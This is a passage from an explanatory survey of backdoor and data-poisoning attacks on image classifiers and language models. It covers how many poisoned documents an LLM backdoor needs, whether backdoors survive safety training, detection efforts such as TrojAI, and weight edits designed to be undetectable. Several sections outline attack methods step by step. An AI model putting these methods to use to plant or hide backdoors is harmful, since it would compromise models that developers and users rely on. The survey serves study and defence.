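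If these chances are 10%, 95% and 90%, the product is $0.1 \times 0.95 \times 0.9 = 0.0855$, or about 9%. In a paper, the same attack would have a success rate of about 86%, because the researchers would have made sure the first step succeeded.

The numbers are invented, and the first one depends heavily on the attacker. It is 1 for the dishonest training company in BadNets. For someone who publishes an altered open-weight model, it is the chance that a particular victim downloads that copy. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can make up for a low chance by reaching many developers. If 1,000 developers each have a 10% chance of using the poisoned data, about 95 of their models will have the backdoor.

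Using more poisoned examples makes the model more likely to learn the backdoor, but it also gives the developer more chances to notice something wrong.

A backdoor with a 9% chance of working on any given input succeeds in a different pattern from a transfer attack with the same chance. In the example, the model has a 9.5% chance of containing the backdoor. If it does, about 90 out of 100 triggered inputs will work, and if it doesn't, none will. A transfer attack with an independent 9% chance on each of 100 pictures will almost certainly work at least once, but is very unlikely to work more than 20 times. The transfer attack is therefore better for someone who needs a single success, and the backdoor is better for someone who needs dozens from the same model and can accept a high risk of getting none.

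### How much poison a language model needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poison as a share of the training data, typically 0.1% for language models. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which few attackers could get into the data.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice as much data. For each combination of model size and data amount, they did three runs each with 100, 250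 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the training data.

A poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The model was supposed to learn to write gibberish after the trigger. To measure this, Souly and colleagues used perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. For a passage of $n$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

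$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and treated a rise in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, yet learned the backdoor from the same number of examples. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which compensates for the smaller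 share of poisoned data.

This makes the first step in the chain look easier than it did. Souly and colleagues estimate that the Wikipedia edits Carlini and colleagues thought possible would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models. That is more than a thousand times the 0.00016% that was enough here. But Souly and colleagues put the documents into the data themselves, so they did not test the first step. A developer who filters out gibberish would probably remove many of these documents before training.

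The figure of 250 is also specific to this backdoor. In a second set of experiments, the researchers took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. But when the batches contained only poisoned examples, the backdoor needed about four batches of 1,024 to become reliable. Concentrating the poisoned examples this way is inefficient, apparently because the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates to learn the behaviour.

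Fine-tuning took far fewer examples. With GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, the German backdoor reached 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. If $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the size of the set, the researchers' best-fitting curve for the success rate was

$$\text{ASR} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

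By this formula, 80% success takes 32 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and 37 in a set of 100,000. The actual runs needed more, so the formula is more reliable for showing that the size of the set hardly matters than for predicting the exact number of poisoned examples needed.

Souly and colleagues conclude that attacks get easier as models grow, because larger datasets offer more places to put the same amount of poison. Their results support this for models of up to 13 billion weights and, for the two smaller sizes, up to about 40 tokens per weight. Leading developers train much larger models, often with far more data per weight. The trend may well continue, but these experiments don't establish how many poisoned documents an attack on such a model would need.

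The behaviours were also simple. A model can write gibberish or change language without planning, whereas an agent has to complete several steps correctly in a row to carry out an attacker's command. The agent backdoor that Syros and colleagues planted needed a large share of poisoned data before it worked on unfamiliar projects. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complicated behaviours need more poison.

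### Networks, training settings and triggers

Whether a model learns a backdoor also depends on the victim's choices. Schwarzschild and colleagues warned in 2020 that the results of poisoning and backdoor attacks varied greatly with the test setup, and that existing methods might not work in realistic conditions. Later experiments with image classifiers also found large differences.

The broadest of these experiments appear in a 2023 paper titled *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), as is the 2025 review of defences. The researchers trained 11,120 backdoored models with four network designs, three sets of pictures and poison rates from 0.5% to 2%. Most of the models used the BadNets method with a coloured square as the trigger. The researchers varied the square's size, colour and position, and trained each combination five times.

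Small changes to the square often decided whether the attack worked. With 1% of the training set poisoned, widening a black square in the corner from 6% to 8% of the picture's width raised the success rate on a ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a 4% black square in a corner worked about 10% of the time on GoogLeNet, while a white one worked almost 90%. With ten classes, a rate of 10% probably means the trigger did nothing, since about a tenth of the pictures belong to the attacker's chosen class anyway.

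No position was best on every dataset. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small squares worked better in the corners than in the middle. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, squares worked in the middle but mostly failed in the corners. Black squares in the corners of MNIST images failed because those corners are already black.

The victim's training method mattered too. All the networks in *SoK* had already been trained on other pictures, and the researchers retrained only some of their layers. When they retrained only the last layer of AlexNet, an older design, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero, but it began to work when they retrained all three final layers. VGG, a larger network with similar final layers, was usually the easiest to backdoor. The researchers think larger networks have more room to learn the extra rule, but they can't fully explain AlexNet's resistance.

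Training settings have a similar effect on language models. Souly and colleagues varied the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and found that an attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to reach 80% success at the highest rate and 90 at the lowest.

Researchers can try thousands of combinations and keep the best, but an attacker who contributes data to a stranger's project has to choose the trigger without knowing the network or how the victim will train it, and may get only one attempt.

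One way around this is to design the trigger on a surrogate model so that it will suit many networks. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Eminence in Shadow*, do this by making pictures of different classes look alike to the surrogate:

1. Start with a random pattern $\varphi$ and blend it faintly into each picture, so that $x' = (1-\alpha)x + \alpha\varphi$, with $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.2.
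2. Run the pictures through the surrogate up to its second-to-last layer, whose output $F(x')$ is a list of features.
3. Adjust the pattern to bring the features of different pictures closer together, by minimising the average of $\|F(x'_i) - F(x'_j)\|_2$ over pairs.
4. Add the finished pattern to a few training pictures and give them the target label.

Because the pattern has to work on pictures of every class, it tends to push them into the gaps between classes. Few clean examples lie there, so a handful of poisoned ones can move the decision boundary without much effect on ordinary pictures.

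In these tests the poison made up 0.01% of the training set, or five pictures in CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 94% to 100% of the time on three convolutional networks, the older kind of image classifier, and 87% to 100% of the time on three transformers. These ranges include cases where the surrogate and the victim's network had different designs. Narcissus, the best of the earlier attacks, succeeded 39.1% of the time on CIFAR-10 at the same poison rate.

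The comparison with older attacks is less reliable than it looks. Feng and colleagues report that BadNets needs a poison rate of at least 7% to succeed more than 90% of the time, but in the 2023 *SoK* it needed only 1% with a large enough square trigger. They also call the loss of clean accuracy negligible, although it reached 7.6 percentage points on TinyImageNet. Ten poisoned pictures out of 100,000 could hardly cause a loss that large, so something else about the training may have differed.

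### Surviving further training

A model may get much more training after it learns a backdoor. Developers train a language model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and their customers may fine-tune it again.

After the backdoor in their German-switching Pythia models reached nearly 100% success, Souly and colleagues trained the models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison with the clean data, but they found no rule that explained the differences. In another run, the rate declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so each further drop took longer than the last.

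Clean training also made this backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. These false activations disappeared much sooner than the backdoor did. Poison that enters early in training may therefore be harder to discover by accident, even though the backdoor has more time to fade.

Backdoors added by fine-tuning could disappear almost entirely. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful questions when the trigger was present. When all the poisoned examples came at the start, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the success rate close to zero. Putting the poisoned examples at the end worked well if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but it failed when the learning rate shrank towards the end, as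 it does in many real training runs.

Training directly against the unwanted behaviour worked even faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and longer training of the same kind brought it almost to zero on Pythia. The researchers knew which behaviour to train against, but a developer usually wouldn't, except when the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, which developers already train their models to refuse.

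Earlier studies of language models disagree about whether backdoors survive later training. According to Souly and colleagues, Yiming Zhang and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors planted in the first stage of training to make models produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, while most of those that made models comply with harmful requests did not. Hubinger and colleagues found in the same year that backdoors could survive standard safety training, especially in larger models, but they planted theirs by fine-tuning. Neither study shows whether a backdoor planted with 250 documents in the first stage of training would survive in a large commercial model. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that survives realistic safety training.

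Results for image classifiers are just as uneven. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, planted backdoors in finished classifiers by changing the weights of their last layers. They then fine-tuned those layers for 20 passes over a few hundred clean pictures. The table gives the attack success rate before and after fine-tuning, averaged over ten runs. SVHN contains pictures of house numbers, and GTSRB contains pictures of German road signs.

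| Network | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 99.5%, then over 99% | 75.5%, then 71.1% | 75.0%, then 4.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5%, then 40.3% | 80.4%, then 3.1% | 60.8%, then 21.9% |
| Vision transformer | 99.6%, then over 99% | 95.5%, then 63.6% | 70.8%, then 56.2% |

The same treatment on the same small network left the backdoor untouched on one set of pictures and almost destroyed it on another. A defender who can't test the trigger can't tell which has happened. Clean accuracy doesn't help, because it recovers quickly either way. On CIFAR-10, the small network's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 79.1% after one round of fine-tuning, close to the 80.2% it had before the attack, while the backdoor stayed fully effective.

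Fine-tuning of this kind can considerably change the attacker's overall chance of success. If it lowered the last factor in the invented example from 0.9 to 0.4, that chance would fall from about 9% to 4%.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Someone who downloads a model usually has the weights but not the training data. In 2019 the US intelligence research agency IARPA announced TrojAI, a programme to find backdoors in this situation, and later extended it to removing them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches to detection.

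**Weight analysis** checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has a set of similar models to compare against. In large models, the traces of a backdoor are too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation among the weights.

**Trigger inversion** tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, a well-known version from 2019, searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give a particular label to any picture. For each label $t$, the defender looks for a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces:

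$$\min_{m,\,p}\; \sum_i L\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p,\; t\big) + \lambda \|m\|_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the search gives to keeping the patch small. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor. An attacker would use the same kind of search to make a universal perturbation, so the search can also find a weakness that nobody planted.

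Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the programme's competitions, particularly once the models got larger. It takes much more computation than weight analysis because the defender has to repeat the search for every label. If each search used 1,000 pictures for ten rounds, a classifier with 1,000 labels would require 10 million passes, twice the 5 million calculated earlier for a full training run.

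Triggers are even harder to find in text than in images. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 125 trillion three-word triggers, and the defender can't adjust a word gradually, as they can the brightness of a pixel. The defender also may not know what the backdoor does, since a language model has no short list of labels to check. A trigger can even be a topic or the course of a conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that such attacks make traditional detection methods for large language models "obsolete and computationally infeasible".

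One of the programme's experiments suggests that knowing the trigger may not be enough to locate the backdoor inside the model. The researchers took a question-answering model with the trigger "playfully" and trained sparse autoencoders on it, which are additional networks that break down a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared the active features in texts with the trigger, with the harmless word "talkative" and with neither, and did the same for a clean model. In several layers, the poisoned model's features differed more between texts than the clean model's did. But the difference also appeared with harmless texts, so the researchers couldn't link any feature to the backdoor.

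An attack is not necessarily obsolete once the defender knows about it. The detector for Zeng and colleagues' neuron edits caught most of the altered models, but it checked for only one kind of edit.

The TrojAI competitions may also give a slightly distorted picture of how reliably backdoors take hold. For one round on language models, the organisers accepted a poisoned model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time and the model still did reasonably well on a general knowledge test. This is sensible in a detection contest, since a model whose backdoor never took hold isn't a fair test, but it means the accepted models can't be used to estimate how often planting a backdoor fails.

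### Removing a backdoor

A defender who suspects that a model has a backdoor can discard the model, but may want to repair it if it was expensive to train. Reese and colleagues describe removing a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance as an unsolved problem. The methods in the programme reduced the danger, but a defender who used them still could not be sure that the model was clean. A repair may also disable the original trigger but leave other triggers working.

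The 2025 *SoK* shows how much the evidence for published defences relies on easy tests. In the 183 defence papers it reviewed, more than 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% on ImageNet. Only about 58% were tested against an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get around it. The paper also reports more than 3,000 new experiments with 16 defences, five attacks and four network designs.

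On MNIST, the best defence kept accuracy at about 99% and cut the average attack success rate to below 10%. On the harder CIFAR-100 photographs, the best overall defence still left the attack success rate at about 25% on convolutional networks. On ImageNet, all but one of the defences either left the backdoor working or severely reduced the model's accuracy, in some cases to almost nothing.

The exception was Meta-Sift, which picks out clean examples from a poisoned dataset before training. On ImageNet it held the attack success rate to 1% or less while accuracy stayed between about 66% and 80%. But it requires the training data, so it can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model. And on CIFAR-100 it stopped Narcissus, the clean-label attack, only by reducing accuracy to below 10%.

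A defence that works on one network may not work on another. One method cut the attack success rate on CIFAR-100 to about 7% on DenseNet, a convolutional network, but only to about 51% on a vision transformer. A method that stops sophisticated attacks may still fail against crude ones. Another method left BadNets, the oldest and simplest of the attacks, with a success rate of 93.8%.

### Backdoors designed to be undetectable

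The failure of today's detectors doesn't rule out better ones. But in 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker could plant a backdoor that no practical detector could find.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model reads part of each input as a message $m(x)$ and another part as a signature $\sigma(x)$:

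$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } \sigma(x) \text{ is a valid signature of } m(x)\\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Someone who can only send inputs to the model would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, and the construction assumes that no efficient method can do this. It does not protect the backdoor from a defender who has the weights, because the signature check is part of the model and may be visible there.

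Goldwasser and colleagues also found backdoors that stay hidden from someone who can read the weights. According to Choudhary and colleagues, the proofs apply only to networks with a single layer of weights drawn at random from a known distribution. Modern classifiers have many layers of trained weights. Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the idea to any neural network, but their method relies on a form of program scrambling that is still impractical.

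Choudhary and colleagues designed their weight edits to close this gap for image classifiers. The attack works as follows:

1. Pick a small set of positions among the inputs to the first of the network's final layers. Together they define a direction $s$, which is zero everywhere else.
2. Compute a trigger that pushes the features of any picture along $s$, without changing any pixel value by more than 24 levels.
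3. Change the weights of some neurons in each final layer so that they respond to $s$ and pass the signal on, until it raises the score of the target label.
4. Add random noise to the same weights to hide the change.

For a neuron with original weights $w$, the noisy and the backdoored versions are

$$w' = w + \eta, \qquad \tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s$$

where each entry of $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\tau^2$, and $\xi$ is a single random number with variance $\sigma^2$. The backdoored weights vary slightly more along $s$ than in other directions. A defender who knew $s$ could measure this easily, but the attacker keeps it secret. If a layer has 512 inputs and $s$ uses 22 of them, there are more than $10^{38}$ sets of positions to consider.

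Finding such a hidden direction is a known problem called sparse principal component analysis. After subtracting $w$ and dividing by $\tau$, the defender has to decide whether the samples come from

$$\mathcal N(0, I) \quad\text{or}\quad \mathcal N\big(0,\; I + \tfrac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\, s s^{\top}\big)$$

Researchers widely believe that no efficient method can do this when $s$ has few enough non-zero entries and the extra variance is small enough. Choudhary and colleagues prove that any efficient detector for their backdoor would also solve this problem. The proof holds even if the defender knows how the attack works.

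It also assumes that, on nearly all inputs, the classifier's top label leads the others by a clear margin and the noise is too small to overturn that lead. The version with noise alone then gives almost the same answers as the original, so it counts as a clean model, and a fair detector should not flag it. In the experiments, the two models agreed on 97.2% to 99.97% of pictures.

Three existing detectors did little better than chance. Choudhary and colleagues tested each one on ten backdoored and ten noise-only models in each of nine settings, and scored it by the absolute difference between the shares of the two groups it flagged. The average score was 0.12, compared with 1 for a perfect detector. They give 0 as the score for random guessing, but with so few models, flipping a coin for each one would score about 0.18 on average. The 0.12 average therefore fits their claim even better than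 they suggest, although one detector reached 0.5 in two settings.

The backdoor was less dependable than many ordinary ones. Average success rates ranged from 60.8% to 99.6%, and on the road signs they varied widely from one run to the next. On house numbers, the trigger worked 75.5% of the time on the backdoored small network but also 28.6% of the time on the clean one, so some of that success didn't come from the backdoor.

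The proof is also weaker in practice than "undetectable" suggests. It shows that a detector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider, but gives no figure for a network of any particular size. In the experiments, a defender who knew what accuracy to expect would often have had good reason to suspect the backdoor after a simple accuracy test. On house numbers, ResNet-18 averaged 94.3% accuracy with noise alone and 85.2% with the backdoor. The vision transformers would have been much harder to catch this way, since they lost at most 1.4 percentage points on average.

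The proof also doesn't cover a defender who can compare the file with the original weights, as is possible with Zeng and colleagues' edits. A cautious defender could reject the noisy copy without knowing whether it contains a backdoor. But the defender has nothing to compare against when the attacker trained the model and never released a clean version.

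## Attacks that fall between the two kinds

Trigger inversion sometimes finds a trigger that nobody planted. A small pattern can change an untampered network's answer on almost any picture, and an attacker who finds that pattern can use it much like a backdoor. This is still an adversarial-example attack under the definitions used so far, because the attacker has not altered the model. But some researchers define a backdoor by its effect, not its origin, and under that definition the two kinds of attack overlap considerably.

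### Universal perturbations and adversarial patches

To make a universal perturbation, the attacker looks for one change $\delta$ that works on many sample pictures at once:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \sum_i L(\theta, x_i + \delta, t)$$

This sum is nearly the same as the part of the backdoor attacker's loss that rewards the label $t$ when the trigger is present. Here, though, the attacker adjusts the pattern while the weights stay fixed, instead of adjusting the weights to suit a fixed trigger. With an adversarial patch, the attacker limits the area of the change instead of its strength, so pixels inside a small region can take any value and the rest of the picture stays the same.

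Gao and colleagues call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because it acts like a trigger but exploits a property the model has anyway. They add that planted triggers usually succeed much more often, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong answer.

The difference in success rates can be small. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels that made an untampered image classifier give one chosen label to 93.82% of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. The classifier came from the official site of PyTorch, a popular software library. Adding the word "tomatoes" to a film review changed an untampered text classifier's answer from positive to negative for 90% of the test reviews.

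Tao and colleagues also say that natural triggers can be smaller than planted ones and therefore harder to notice. Their natural patch covers 0.9% of the picture, and the planted trigger they compare it with covers 4.6%. But that planted trigger was large. The ImageNet backdoor Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov planted used nine pixels, about a fiftieth of the 484 in the natural patch. A planted trigger can be this small because the attacker trains the network to respond to it, whereas an attacker who has to find a natural trigger must accept whatever size works.

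Wu and Zhang (2025), in *CUBA*, rate universal perturbations below backdoors in almost every respect. They describe the resulting errors as "uncontrolled random", the success rate as moderate and the threat as temporary, while they call backdoors permanent. They were introducing a backdoor attack themselves, and they give no measurements with these ratings. The description "uncontrolled random" is true only of untargeted perturbations, since the patch that Tao and colleagues found led to a single label. The contrast between temporary and permanent is also doubtful, because a universal perturbation keeps working until someone changes the model, and fine-tuning can remove a backdoor too.

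*Where* to draw the line is partly a matter of convention. *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) goes by whether the model is contaminated. By that test, the phrases that Wallace and colleagues found for misleading untampered text models are universal perturbations, although Wallace and colleagues called them "universal adversarial triggers". Tao and colleagues ignore the model's history and look for four properties:

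1. The model is accurate on ordinary inputs.
2. Adding the trigger makes it give the attacker's label.
3. The same trigger works on most of the inputs the attacker wants to change.
4. A person would still give the altered input its original label.

The fourth condition allows a visible sticker, which a small perturbation budget would rule out. The third allows the "same trigger" to be a fixed rule that produces a different pattern for each picture. Tao and colleagues used one such rule to make an untampered network label every cat in their test as a bird. This kind of rule is hard to distinguish from an attack that computes a new perturbation for each input.

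A study of 56 untampered models found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Scanners designed for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them. To find a natural backdoor, the attacker needs the model's weights and a few sample inputs, which is the white-box access usually needed to make adversarial examples.

An attacker can also combine the two methods by using a universal perturbation as the trigger for a planted backdoor. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) cites an argument by Xia and colleagues that strengthening a flaw the model already has is easier than planting a new one. *Silent Killer* (2023) describes an early version of the method:

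1. On a surrogate model, compute one perturbation that moves pictures from a source class to the target class.
2. Add it to some training pictures from the source class and give them the target label.
3. After the victim has trained on the data, add the same perturbation to new pictures of the source class.

In a clean-label version, the attacker computes a pattern that increases the surrogate model's confidence that pictures of the target class belong to that class. The pattern changed the training pictures by at most 16 brightness levels, but the attacker had to raise this to 48 at test time, which made the trigger fairly visible.

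These attacks need a surrogate that resembles the victim's network, and earlier versions required one trained on the victim's whole dataset. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* instead computes the perturbation on the public CLIP model, so the attacker needs only part of the data.

The combined attack is a backdoor because the attacker alters the training data, but part of its success may come from the perturbation alone. To tell how much, researchers also have to test the trigger on a clean model, as Choudhary and colleagues did.

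### Natural trojans

TrojAI, the US programme for finding backdoors, had reason to study triggers that nobody planted, because if clean models have them, a detector based on trigger inversion may raise false alarms. Reese and colleagues studied this experimentally with the programme's road-sign classifiers, some clean and some backdoored. They prefer the term "natural vulnerabilities", because "trojan" implies that somebody intended the weakness.

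The researchers optimised patches against each model and varied their size and position. Background patches were 16, 32 or 48 pixels across, in pictures of 256 by 256 pixels. Patches on the sign covered from 5% to 75% of it. They ran each attack five times from different random starting points.

The largest patches worked on nearly all the models, because a patch that big can act as the main sign in the picture. The smallest background patches typically succeeded less than 20% of the time. The small patches on the sign, covering 5% to 15% of it, most resembled the planted triggers. Some succeeded more than 80% of the time, but only on backdoored models.

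Many of these strong patches reproduced the backdoor. When the sign's true class had a planted trigger, 73% of them produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and most looked similar to it. When the researchers excluded patches that shared a class with a planted trigger, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to attack. No small patch on a sign then succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues conclude that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack, though natural ones can still be dangerous.

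Tao and colleagues, by contrast, describe natural and planted backdoors as equally exploitable. Their 93.82% is one example from a large search, so it is weak evidence about a typical model or target label. The TrojAI comparison is biased towards planted triggers, because the organisers designed them to be reliable and many of the models had some training against adversarial examples. Both results are consistent with some clean models having a very good natural trigger and most attackers having to settle for a worse one.

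The trigger can also be an ordinary part of the scene. A model that has seen many schools with football pitches but few military bases with them may label a base with a pitch as a school. Reese and colleagues point out that a military could build a pitch to cause this error. The attacker would then not have changed the model or digitally edited the picture.

To look for such shortcuts, Reese and colleagues trained a classifier on more than a million satellite pictures and compared its error rates under different conditions. Its error rate on military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and pictures taken at other times. The hour may not have caused the difference, since the morning pictures could also come from different places. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, and they did not test whether anyone could exploit such a shortcut.

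### Changing the input and the model together

Pang, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of Evil Twins*, treat both attacks as special cases of a single problem. Their attacker has a set $\mathcal T$ of pictures to get misclassified and may change the pictures, the model or both. With $x_0$ for an original picture and $\theta_0$ for the original weights, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{\theta \in \mathcal F_\rho(\theta_0)} \; \mathbb{E}_{x_0\in\mathcal T}\Big[\min_{x \in \mathcal F_\varepsilon(x_0)} L(\theta, x, t)\Big]$$

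The set $\mathcal F_\varepsilon(x_0)$ contains the pictures within the usual perturbation budget. The set $\mathcal F_\rho(\theta_0)$ contains the weights that leave the model's answers on other inputs nearly the same, so $\rho$ is a second budget, for side effects. Pang and colleagues give names to the attacker's three aims:

- **Efficacy** means that the model gives the attacker's label, with high confidence.
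- **Fidelity** means that the altered picture still looks like the original.
- **Specificity** means that the model behaves as before on all other inputs.

No attacker can fully achieve all three. Getting the wrong label requires a change to the picture, which costs fidelity, or a change to the model, which costs specificity. Restricting the formula in different ways gives the familiar attacks:

| Restriction | Resulting attack |
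|---|---|
| $\rho = 0$ and a single picture | Adversarial example |
| $\varepsilon = 0$ | A poisoned model that mislabels chosen pictures with no change to them |
| The same change to every picture, and one target label | Backdoor |

The poisoned model in the second row has no trigger, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. If the attacker in the third row also cannot change the model ($\rho = 0$), the result is a universal perturbation.

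Solving the full problem exactly is impractical, so Pang and colleagues turn the two budgets into penalties:

$$\min_{x,\theta}\; L(\theta, x, t) + \lambda\,\ell_f(x) + \nu\,\ell_s(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_f$ measures the change to the picture and $\ell_s$ the effect on other inputs. The attacker chooses $\lambda$ and $\nu$ to decide which kind of change to avoid more. For a single picture, the algorithm then works on the two in turn:

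1. Start with the original picture and the original weights.
2. Keep the weights fixed and improve the picture with projected gradient descent.
3. Keep the new picture fixed and retrain the model on its ordinary training data mixed with copies of the picture, labelled $t$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither changes much, which usually takes fewer than 20 rounds.

They tested this on four sets of pictures, including photographs of skin lesions that a network sorts into seven diagnoses. In their results, a fidelity loss of 0.2 means a fifth of the change to the picture that an adversarial example alone would need, and a specificity loss of 0.2 means a fifth of the damage that changing the model alone would do. Changing the model alone lowered the skin-lesion network's accuracy by only about 1.6 percentage points, so a fifth of that damage is roughly 0.3 points.

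With both losses held at 0.2, the network's average confidence in the attacker's diagnosis was as follows:

| What the attacker changes | Confidence in the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Only the picture | about 0.25 |
| Only the model | about 0.4 |
| Both | above 0.8 |

Pang and colleagues call this "mutual reinforcement". Some of the gain is unsurprising, because the joint attacker can change both the picture and the model, while each of the others can change only one. They compare the joint attack with each part alone, so these figures don't show how much of the gain comes from optimising the two changes together. An attacker who made an adversarial picture first and then trained the model on it might do nearly as well.

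Their explanation for the effect is geometric. To change the label of one unaltered picture, the attacker has to push the decision boundary out until it reaches the picture. This makes a bulge, and other inputs inside the bulge also get the wrong label. If the picture moves part of the way to meet the boundary, the bulge can be smaller. Suppose the picture covers a fraction $z$ of the distance and there are $n$ input values. For a shallow bulge, the formula in the paper then reduces to roughly

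$$\frac{\text{side effects of the joint attack}}{\text{side effects of changing only the model}} \approx (1-z)^{(n+1)/2}$$

Because $n$ is large, changing the picture slightly should remove nearly all the side effects. In the experiments, it helped, but much less than that. On road signs, raising the fidelity loss from 0 to 0.05 cut the specificity loss by about half, while the formula predicts a cut of almost 100% for a picture with thousands of pixel values. The formula therefore gets the direction of the effect right but overestimates its size.

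An attacker who changes both the picture and the model can also choose which defence is more likely to catch the attack. A defender who inspects inputs will see little if the attacker mostly changes the model, and one who inspects models will see little if the attacker mostly changes the picture. On ImageNet pictures, raising the fidelity loss (a measure of how much the picture changes) from 0 to 0.35 increased one input detector's detection rate from 17% to 53% and reduced a model detector's rate from 63% to 44%.

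The two attacks are closely related mathematically, but the formula leaves out what each attacker can get access to, as Pang and colleagues say. The joint attacker has to get an altered model into use and then submit an altered picture to it. Most backdoor attackers also need both kinds of access, which is much more than an ordinary adversarial example requires.

### Adversarial attacks on a backdoored model

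A planted backdoor may also change how a model responds to an ordinary adversarial attack. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong label, on CIFAR-10 classifiers. A clean classifier spread its wrong answers almost evenly over the other nine classes, which would put about 11% in each. A backdoored classifier gave more than 40% of the altered pictures the backdoor's target label.

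Niu and colleagues saw the same drift with each of the ten classes as the target, with several kinds of trigger, and on other datasets. The adversarial examples produced features inside the network much like those of pictures with the trigger. Niu and colleagues suspect that the backdoor leaves neurons that are easy to activate, and that the attack finds those neurons first. For a simple linear classifier, they prove that a large part of the adversarial perturbation points in the direction of the trigger.

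More recent experiments contradict this. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, also attacked backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers without choosing a label, and found that the backdoor's target label was among the least common wrong answers. For a backdoor whose trigger slightly warps the picture, only 1.03% of the results had the target label. Abad and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest decision boundary, and the backdoor's region is usually farther away.

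They don't discuss the earlier finding, and the reason for the disagreement is unclear. Their networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for at most 20 epochs on the poisoned data, which could have affected where the boundaries lie. Either way, a defender should not rely on drift as a test, because a model without it may still have a backdoor.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

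The main claim of Abad and colleagues is that a backdoor responds to many patterns besides its original trigger, and that removing the response to one can leave the others working. They look for such patterns in the network's features, the list of numbers $F(x)$ that it computes just before choosing a label. The average difference between the features of triggered and clean pictures gives a direction $d$. Starting from a clean picture, their attack then maximises

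$$J(x) = -L(\theta, x, t) + \beta\,\langle F(x), d\rangle$$

by projected gradient steps. The first term pushes the picture towards the target label. The second pushes its features the way the original trigger would, and $\beta$ sets how much that counts.

They applied this attack to models that two published defences, BAN and NAD, had already repaired by fine-tuning. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10, where chance would produce about 10%.

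| Original trigger | Original, after BAN | New pattern, after BAN | Original, after NAD | New pattern, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
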